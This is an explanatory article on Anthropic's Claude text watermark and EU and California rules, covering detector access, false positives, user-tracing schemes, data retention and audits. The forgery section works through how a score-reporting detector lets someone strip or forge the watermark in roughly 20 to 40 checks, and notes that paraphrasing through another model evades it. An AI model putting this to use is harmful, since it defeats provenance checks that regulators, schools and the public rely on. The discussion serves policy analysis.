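Pasting a text into Claude and asking "Did you write this?" doesn't test for the watermark, because Claude receives the words without the key or scores needed to check them. Anthropic's August post doesn't discuss this, but it follows from the published method, in which separate software uses the key and the model does not.

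Claude can still comment on a text's style or say who it thinks wrote it, and its answer may sound confident. But its view on who wrote the text would be a guess, even if Claude had written it in another chat. If the text appears earlier in the same chat, Claude can recognise it without any watermark. An approved organisation could also connect Claude to the detection API and have it report the result, but the API would run the test.

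## Why is the detector not open to everyone?

The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic signed in July 2026, generally requires AI companies to offer detectors that anyone can use. It makes an exception for watermarks in plain text because they are harder to detect reliably, so Anthropic can limit access to its detector to experts.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained why it uses this exception. Its list of eligible organisations closely matches the experts named in the Code, so it probably designed the preview around those rules.

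### What the Code requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires AI output to be "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", but doesn't specify who must be able to detect it. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. Its final version came out in June. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July.

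| | Images, audio and video | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Required marks | Signed metadata and a watermark | A watermark, unless the text is under 200 tokens |
| Who can use the watermark detector | The general public, if the content may reach them | The provider may admit only verified experts with a legitimate need |
| Price | Free | Free |
| Must the result include a confidence score? | No | No |

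Plain text here means words without a file around them, such as a chat reply or the text on a web page. A PDF or Word document can hold metadata, so it needs both marks.

The experts are largely the groups on Anthropic's list, from regulators to civil society organisations. Signatories must give them access to the detector, subject to suitable controls, and can't charge them or limit how many checks they run. Only small providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge other heavy users, which rules out Anthropic.

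The Code also specifies how submitted text must be handled, which Anthropic's help page doesn't. Signatories must delete the text immediately after the check and may not use it for unrelated purposes. They can keep limited data, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse. A newsroom worried about an unpublished article can therefore point to a written commitment, although it can't verify what happens on Anthropic's servers.

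The rules on reporting confidence are looser. The Code (Bontcheva and colleagues) requires results that ordinary people can understand and that identify the kind of mark found. A provider may also report how much of the text its AI produced, or which parts, but doesn't have to give a probability. It must measure its detector's error rates on texts of different lengths and subjects, and show regulators its compliance documents on request. The Code doesn't clearly require the provider to publish those error rates.

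The exception for text is temporary but has no end date. It lasts until more reliable detectors become the state of the art. Anthropic hasn't published its detection rates, so the public can't judge how close Claude's detector is to that point.

### California's law

California's AI Transparency Act and the EU's marking rules both took effect on 2 August 2026. The California law requires AI providers with at least a million users to offer a public detector. The EU rules don't require one for plain text, although Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, describes both laws as requiring public detectors.

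California's law doesn't require Anthropic to make its text detector public either. The version enacted in 2024 requires public detectors for images, video and audio, but not for text.

Even where the law requires public access, people may not get a useful tool. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 large providers in August and found no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Of the rest, only one had a detector that recognised every test image made with its own AI. They left Anthropic out because Claude doesn't generate photorealistic images or video.

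### How an open detector could help people remove or forge the watermark

*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) describes two risks. Someone could remove the watermark from a model's text to hide where it came from, or add the watermark to text the model didn't write, perhaps to make the developer look responsible for hateful or false material.

A detector that reports an exact score would help with both. The 400-token example from the earlier sections scores 4.0 standard deviations above chance, and the threshold is 2.3. Someone without a detector would have to replace about 42 scattered words to bring the expected score down to the threshold.

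With a detector, the same person can change one word, check the text again, and keep the change only if the score falls. Each replacement gives five tokens new random scores, so some changes help much more than others. Keeping only the helpful ones lowers the score by about 0.18 standard deviations each time, compared with 0.05 for a blind change. The text would typically pass after about 20 checks, with ten words changed.

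A forger can use the same method in reverse, starting with a typical human-written text of 400 tokens and keeping only the changes that raise the score. After roughly 40 checks and 15 changed words, the text would test positive even though Claude wrote none of it.

These figures apply to a detector that reports small changes in the score. A yes-or-no answer would be much less useful to a forger, who couldn't tell whether a change had helped until the text crossed the threshold. Each thoroughly reworded version would have only about a 1% chance of testing positive. Someone removing the watermark would still learn when to stop editing, but would have to change more words than with a score.

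In *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Paul Friedl describes a "detection dilemma" in which a detector becomes easier to get around as more people can use it. He also wants the Code to take this risk more seriously for photos, video and audio, where public access is the default and determined bad actors have the most to gain.

Keeping the detector closed only partly protects the text watermark. Someone who wants to hide Claude's involvement can have another company's model rewrite the text, which usually makes the watermark undetectable, and they don't need a detector to do this. A forger can change a few important words in a real answer from Claude, such as by adding "not", and leave most of the watermark in place. An open detector would be more useful to someone who wants to remove the watermark while keeping nearly all of Claude's wording, or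 to add it to someone else's text while changing very little.

The Code's drafters recognise the security problem and require signatories to protect access if uncontrolled use could weaken the watermark. But their stated reason for the text exception is that the results may be misleading or have low confidence.

### Unreliable results in public hands

OpenAI's reasons also concern reliability and use more than forgery. It cites the technical limitations that its editing tests confirmed, and notes that people are still forming their views on the benefits and responsible uses of text watermarks.

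Because the detector can miss watermarks, a negative result is only weak evidence that Claude didn't write the text, but false positives do more direct harm. If the public ran a million checks a day on text written without Claude, a 1% false positive rate would produce 10,000 false flags. A closed detector has the same error rate but makes fewer errors because fewer people use it.

Open access would also let someone look for a reason to accuse a particular person. Suppose a critic checks 100 articles by a journalist who has never used Claude. If the false positive rate is 1% and the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that the detector flags at least one article. The critic could then publish that result without mentioning the other 99. An approved organisation could do this too, but Anthropic can withdraw that organisation's access.

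Even correct detector results can hurt people who used Claude openly and within the rules. Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) uses the comparison to a scarlet letter in its title. A scarlet letter shames its wearer because everyone can see it, and a public detector would make the watermark more like one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Walter Pasquarelli, of the University of Cambridge, pointed to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. That may be a legitimate choice, but readers could reject a person's own argument because Claude translated it.

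### The case for opening it

The strongest objection to the restriction is that an institution can use the detector against someone who can't use it. A student can't check an essay before handing it in, or confirm that a university's result is genuine.

Under the Code, anyone who runs a check can download a digitally signed record of the result, which includes the time, the detector's identity and a hash of the submitted text (a short code calculated from its exact characters). The student can ask the university for this record and compare its hash with the hash of their own file. If the hashes match, the university tested the same text. If they don't, the university may have tested another version, or the files may differ by as little as a single space.

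With access to the detector, the student could check earlier drafts, or show that it also flags things they wrote before Claude had a watermark. Running it again on the same text would be less useful. It wouldn't reveal a false positive, because the same text and key give the same score.

The public also has an interest in knowing what AI wrote. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) uses the term "Machine-Only Transparency" for marks that software can read but people looking at the content can't. Ball's example is a marked image in a group chat, where the friend who receives it can't see the mark. This objection to restricting the detector is stronger for text, because someone who receives an image may at least have a public detector to try.

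The law doesn't rely on watermarks alone to inform people. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission says that invisible marks aren't enough to tell people they are talking to an AI system, and that they need a notice they can perceive. The guidelines aren't binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the Act. Published text may also need a visible label, but that duty has wide exceptions, so readers will often have neither a label nor a detector.

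Scott Aaronson, whose 2022 proposal led to this family of watermarks, shares some of the critics' frustration. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, Byrne (2026) reported for EUobserver on 2 December that Aaronson was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public lacked effective detection tools. Opening today's detectors to everyone would only partly address his complaint, because they perform poorly on short or edited text.

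### What OpenAI and Google offer

OpenAI and Google also keep their text detectors from the general public.

| Company | Text detector, late 2026 | Detectors for other content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approved organisations, and businesses that must check their own Claude output | Free public checker for Content Credentials in files |
| OpenAI | Access starts with researchers | Public tools for images and audio |
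| Google | No public detector for Gemini text, and no clear way to apply | Public image checks in the Gemini app; a SynthID Detector portal for journalists and verification professionals |

Anthropic's stated policy is broader than OpenAI's because it lists newsrooms, schools and regulators as well as researchers. OpenAI has also limited where it adds its watermark. Rijo reported in October that ChatGPT and Codex text would carry it in the EU, and that API developers could choose to turn it on. A researcher checking ChatGPT text from outside the EU may therefore find no watermark because none was added.

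Google's position on text is the least clear. The company included text when it announced the SynthID Detector in May 2025, but the detector's application form now covers only images, audio and video. Google may still check Gemini text for selected partners. Developers can use Google's published SynthID-Text code to mark and check text with their own keys, but those keys can't detect the watermark in text from Gemini.

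### Limits on checks

Anthropic could open the detector to the public but allow each person only a few checks a day. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage such limits as a defence against attacks. The experts would be exempt because they are entitled to unlimited checks.

With five checks a day, the forgery that took 40 checks would take eight days. That would discourage casual attempts, but someone with several accounts could go faster. Anthropic could require proof of identity, but then people would have to identify themselves just to check a text. Anthropic also couldn't easily notice that someone was testing 40 versions of the same essay, because the Code forbids it to keep verbatim copies.

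Giving the public only a yes-or-no answer would hinder forgery more than a daily limit on checks would, but an honest user couldn't tell a borderline result from a very strong one. Neither measure would make the detector more accurate.

A narrower option is to let anyone accused of using Claude have the disputed text checked through an independent body, such as a student ombudsman. One or two checks would not help a forger much. Someone would have to pay for the staff, and the ombudsman would have to explain why a repeated positive result isn't new evidence.

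### A third party that holds the keys

Anthropic could give its key to a regulator or a university, which would run the checks itself. Detection doesn't require running Claude, so it could take fairly little computing power. Users wouldn't have to send texts to Anthropic, and the regulator or university could publish its own error rates.

The main risk is a leak of the key, because anyone who has it can work out which words score well and forge a watermarked text without using the detector. Anthropic could switch to a new key after a leak, but it would still need the old one to check older texts, and nobody could rule out forgery in those.

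The Code requires something similar only if a company stops offering its own detector without a replacement, for example because it goes out of business. The company must then hand the detector to the authorities so that they can still check old content.

### One detector for several companies

Someone who suspects that a text is AI-generated usually doesn't know which model may have written it. *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which 100 companies run the same open model, each with its own key. A reader would have to check 100 separate detectors.

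By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. The law firm Freshfields says the aim is to let people verify content without running each provider's detector in turn. Bontcheva and colleagues allow several designs:

- **A common access method:** One service sends the text to the relevant companies' detectors and presents their answers together. More companies may see the text.
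- **A public signpost:** A second mark, which anyone can read, shows which detector to use. In plain text, this mark would have to share the same limited word choices as the main watermark, and anyone could check whether they had removed it.
- **A shared detector:** A group of companies runs one service that others can join. The companies have to trust its security, and if it holds all their keys, one leak could affect all of them.

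Companies may also use another method that works equally well. None of these designs requires public access to text detection, so a shared detector could still be limited to experts.

Checking a text for many watermarks also produces more false positives. If ten independent detectors each have a false positive rate of 1%, a text written without AI has nearly a 10% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. With Hof's 100 detectors, the chance is 63%.

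The operator can fix this with stricter thresholds, but will then miss more AI text. To keep the overall false-positive rate at about 1%, each of ten detectors would need a rate of 0.1%, which in the school example cuts detection from 80% to about 53%. With 100 detectors, detection would fall to about 29%. A signpost avoids most of this loss because the reader runs only one detector.

### Watermarks that anyone can verify

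Cryptographers have proposed watermarks with two keys. The company uses a private key to add the watermark, and anyone can check it with a public key that is useless for making new ones. One way to do this is to hide a digital signature in the wording:

1. The model writes a short passage, and the software uses the private key to calculate a signature for it, which is a long string of zeros and ones.
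2. The model writes the next few words. A public formula turns them into a zero or a one. If that doesn't match the next digit of the signature, the software draws different words.
3. The software repeats this until the text contains the whole signature.
4. A reader's software recovers the digits and uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to the first passage.

A forger could copy a whole signed passage but couldn't produce a valid signature for a new one. An accused student could run the check themselves without sending the essay to anyone.

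A watermark that carries a signature needs a long text and is easily broken. A common type of signature has 512 digits. If each digit takes four tokens, the signature alone needs 2,048 tokens, about ten times the length at which the Code starts to require a watermark. Predictable text would need even more, because the model has fewer alternatives. Changing one word in the signed passage makes the signature invalid, and changes elsewhere can corrupt its digits. Error correction can repair some of those digits, but it requires even more text.

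Public verification also makes the watermark easier to remove. Anyone could repeatedly edit a text and check it on their own computer, and no company could limit the number of attempts.

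## Can the watermark be traced to a user or a conversation?

Anthropic said in August that the watermark "carries no identifying information", and that nothing in it or its key would let anyone recover information about the user, their organisation or their chats with Claude. The method Anthropic describes is consistent with this. But the statement covers only the watermark and the key, and Anthropic also keeps records of conversations, which can be used to identify a person whether or not the text has a watermark.

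### Why a shared key doesn't identify anyone

The software picks each token using the key and the few tokens before it. If Anthropic uses the same key for every customer, the calculation doesn't depend on the account, the date or the chat.

If a student and a lawyer both get an answer containing "The weather today was cold and overcast", the detector computes the same scores for that sentence in both texts, because it uses the same key and the same words. Their full answers will differ, so the totals will too, but both totals should be above 0.5 for the same reason, and they don't show which person got which text.

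Researchers call this a zero-bit watermark because it carries no message beyond its own presence. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) puts SynthID-Text in this category. Anthropic refers to "our key" but hasn't said outright that all customers share one. Using several keys, such as one for each model or a new one every year, would also fit its claim, as long as the choice of key didn't depend on the customer.

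### Hiding a user number in the text

The method could be adapted to identify people, for example with a multi-bit watermark, which hides a string of zeros and ones in the wording. Giving each of 100 million users a different number takes 27 bits, since 26 bits allow only about 67 million combinations.

Yoo, Ahn and Kwak (2023), in *Advancing Beyond Identification*, proposed such a watermark to trace people who use a model for disinformation. It works like this:

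1. At each token, the key and the context tokens select one position in the user's number, such as the twelfth bit.
2. The software favours one set of words if that bit is 0 and a different set if it is 1.
3. The detector recalculates the position for every token and notes which set the word came from.
4. For each position, the set with the most words gives the bit.

Yoo and colleagues built this on a green-list watermark, but *MirrorMark* (2026) describes a multi-bit watermark that can carry a message using SynthID's tournament. Anthropic's choice of SynthID-Text therefore doesn't by itself rule out embedding a user number in the text.

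The main difficulty is that the detector now has to recover 27 bits from the same text instead of one yes-or-no answer. In the 400-token example from the earlier sections, each bit would get about 15 tokens, six in ten of which would indicate the correct value. The majority would be right for about 79% of the bits, so the detector would recover the whole number only about 0.2% of the time. A 90% chance of recovering it would take about 4,600 tokens, or roughly 3,500 words. If somebody then replaced 10% of the tokens at random, the same chance would take about 13,500 tokens. More layers and better coding would reduce these figures, but recovering a user number will always take more text than detecting whether the watermark is present.

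The message also makes ordinary detection harder. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Yoo and colleagues detected 98% of watermarked texts that carried no message and 91% of those with a 32-bit message. Paraphrasing did much more damage. When GPT-3.5 reworded 500-token texts carrying 8 bits, enough to distinguish only 256 users, the detector got nearly 80% of the bits right. If the errors were independent, all 8 bits would be right about one time in six.

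Newer methods have the same weakness. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab et al., 2026) presents a method that makes every token carry some evidence about every bit. It outperformed eight earlier methods in most of the paper's tests. With settings that had little effect on text quality, it hid 32-bit messages in answers of 250 to 350 tokens. After 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms, the detector got 71% of the bits right and almost never recovered a complete message. After a paraphrase by GPT-5-mini, it got 51% right, barely better than guessing.

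Gloaguen and colleagues also point out that many of these detectors produce a message even when the text has no watermark. With 27-bit user numbers, about three-quarters of all possible numbers would belong to a real user, so such a detector would name an innocent person for about three in four newspaper articles from 1995. Adding seven check bits would reduce this to less than 1%, but the text would then have to carry 34 bits.

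### Giving each user a separate key

Anthropic could instead give each user a different key. To trace a text, it would test the text against every key and look for an unusually high score. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) explored a version of this approach.

Every extra key adds another chance of a false match. If each of 100 million keys had a false positive rate of 1%, a text written without Claude would match about a million users. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each key's rate could be no higher than about 1 in 10 billion. The table shows the effect on the one-layer example, before any editing.

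| Separate keys | False positive rate allowed per key | Chance of matching the right key, 400 tokens | Tokens needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 96% | 320 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 620 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 22% | 900 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | Under 1% | 1,450 |

A watermark with a separate key for each of 100 large companies would need much less text to identify the source than one with a separate key for every user. That would make it much easier to build, so the part of Anthropic's claim that covers organisations is worth checking separately.

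Testing a 400-token text against 100 million keys would also take about 40 billion seed calculations, compared with about 400 for a single key.

A false positive rate of 1 in 10 billion is also hard to guarantee. Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten keys, a million checks in all, and found that standard statistical tests gave far more false positives than the theory predicted. One cause was repetition, because a phrase that happens to score well counts again each time it recurs. One text without a watermark got a score that should occur about once in 10²¹ tries. Exact tests that counted each combination of context and token only once brought the results into line with the theory, but a million checks are too few to directly confirm a rate of 1 in 10 billion.

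A company could also combine a signal shared by all users with one specific to each user. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a system in which the provider can check for its watermark without identifying anyone, then run a separate trace that checks users one by one. The trace may fail if editing has erased too much of the watermark, even when the basic check still works.

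### The conversation records Anthropic keeps

If Anthropic still has the conversation, it could find out who received a text without using a watermark, by searching its stored outputs for a distinctive sentence. The account details could then lead to a person or company. This might work even when editing has made the watermark undetectable, since a dozen unchanged words in a row can be enough to find a match.

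Anthropic's retention rules depend on the product. The table gives the rules as of mid-2026, taken from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* for consumer accounts and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for business customers.

| Type of record | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Saved chats in consumer and business apps | Users can delete them at any time; deleted chats leave Anthropic's storage within 30 days |
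| Consumer chats that the user allows for training | Up to 5 years in training systems, in de-identified form |
| API inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days by default |
| Chats flagged for breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years for the text and 7 years for the safety scores |
| Feedback and the data attached to it | 5 years |

Anthropic can keep chats longer if the law requires it or to enforce its usage policy. The two pages don't cover when Anthropic gives records to courts or the police, but a valid legal order could require it to hand over what it has.

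Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't normally keep their prompts and outputs. Not every API feature qualifies. Features that need storage keep only what is technically necessary, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

The most capable models are also an exception. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that since 9 June 2026 the company has required 30 days of retention for Mythos-class models, even for customers with zero retention, so that it can look for misuse that shows up only across many requests. The rule probably covers both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the page discusses together because they share an underlying model. When a customer uses these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, the retained data stays with the cloud provider, so an investigator might have to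 ask Amazon or Google for the records.

If an employee has Claude write an anonymous complaint about their company and deletes the chat the same day, Anthropic may still have a copy that links the complaint to the employee's account for up to 30 days. A positive watermark result could help an investigator work out which AI company to ask. Once the copy is gone, a positive result can't link the complaint to the employee.

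Yoo and colleagues see multi-bit watermarks as a way to trace misuse without storing everyone's conversations. Claude's watermark, by contrast, is anonymous according to Anthropic, but the stored conversations are not.

### Other ways a text can lead to a person

A Word document may contain its author's name and a history of edits. Removing either this information or the watermark doesn't affect the other.

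The writing itself can also identify its author. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports that Claude recognised a writer from a short piece of her unpublished work. It had more trouble with her friends who had published little online, and once named two of her close friends instead of the real author. The risk is greater for text that Claude only proofread, because it keeps most of the author's style.

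Checking a text can expose information too, because the text goes to Anthropic. The EU Code of Practice requires Anthropic to delete the text immediately after the check. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to design detectors that, where technically possible, receive only a processed version of the text that doesn't reveal its meaning.

Anthropic makes similar promises about the watermark and Content Credentials. It says that a credential "carries no identifying information about the user", which is easier to check because anyone can read what the credential contains.

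The Code requires this kind of metadata to include a time stamp if the system knows the time. A time stamp doesn't identify anyone by itself, but someone with access to Anthropic's records could use it to narrow down which chat produced a file.

### Does the Code require Anthropic to log what Claude writes?

The watermark can't be traced to a user or a conversation. In the Code, Bontcheva and colleagues make logging and fingerprinting optional. With logging, a company keeps a record of its AI's output and checks disputed text against it. With fingerprinting, the company stores a condensed description of each output that can still match after some changes. The Code suggests logging may suit text better, while fingerprinting may suit images and audio. According to Freshfields, the first draft required both "where necessary".

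A match in a log that holds only text shows that the company's AI wrote the text, without identifying the user. If the log also holds account numbers, a match points to the user as well.

The Code limits logging for this purpose to the AI's output and says it creates no general duty to keep prompts. Companies that choose to log must let users see the logging policy and control what is stored and for how long. They must also delete the logs once they have served their purpose. Logging and fingerprinting cannot replace the required marks.

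Anthropic lists two techniques for marking Claude's output, the text watermark and Content Credentials. Its help page doesn't mention logging or fingerprinting, which suggests but doesn't confirm that it uses neither for this purpose. Anthropic does keep conversation records to run its products and enforce its policies, but its retention pages don't describe using them to check where a text came from.

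### How far can outsiders check the claim?

Outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's claim by inspecting the system, because the key and the production software are secret. But they can test whether different accounts get the same watermark.

Desyatirikov's fruit test, which had Claude write a long number and then choose a fruit, could be adapted to check whether two accounts share a watermark key. Two people with separate accounts would use the same model and settings, have Claude write the same number and choose a fruit a few hundred times, and compare how often it picked each fruit. They would then repeat this with other numbers. If the accounts share a key, Claude should favour the same fruits in both accounts for any given number.

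Two unrelated keys could have clearly different effects. In the one-layer "overcast" and "grey" example, a key raises the chance of "overcast" in a quarter of contexts, lowers it in another quarter and doesn't change it in the other half. Two unrelated keys would therefore have the same effect in three out of eight contexts on average. The chance that they would have the same effect in all of ten different contexts is about 1 in 18,000.

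A hidden user number would be harder to notice. Two random numbers agree on about half their bits, and some contexts don't favour either word, so the two accounts would match in about three contexts out of four in a one-layer tournament version of Yoo and colleagues' method. The testers would need about 40 contexts to reduce the chance of a match in every one to 1 in 100,000.

Matching results would be good evidence that those accounts had the same watermark at the time, but they wouldn't rule out a much weaker identifying signal, or one that Anthropic added only for people it was investigating. Different results wouldn't prove tracking, since Anthropic might have changed the key between the tests or given the two accounts slightly different versions of the model.

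Access to the detector would help less. If it recognises text from many accounts, those accounts probably share a signal, but their text could also carry a personal one. But if a watermark contains additional information, the Code requires the company to include it in the detection results. Read literally, this means Anthropic would have to report a hidden user number to the organisation running the check.

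An independent audit could go much further. The auditor would need to confirm that:

- the software calculates each seed only from the key and the context tokens, with no account or chat number
- the choice of key doesn't depend on the user or organisation
- Anthropic keeps no list linking keys to customers
- the software in the audit is the same software that serves the public

Under the Code, the national authorities that enforce the AI Act can request access to Anthropic's marking and detection systems. Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, so an authority could examine the system without publishing the key. The tests the Code requires measure how well the watermark works, not whether it identifies users, so an authority would have to raise that question itself. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an independent audit on that question. If it commissions one, the auditor would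 need to repeat it after major changes, because an update could add identifying information.
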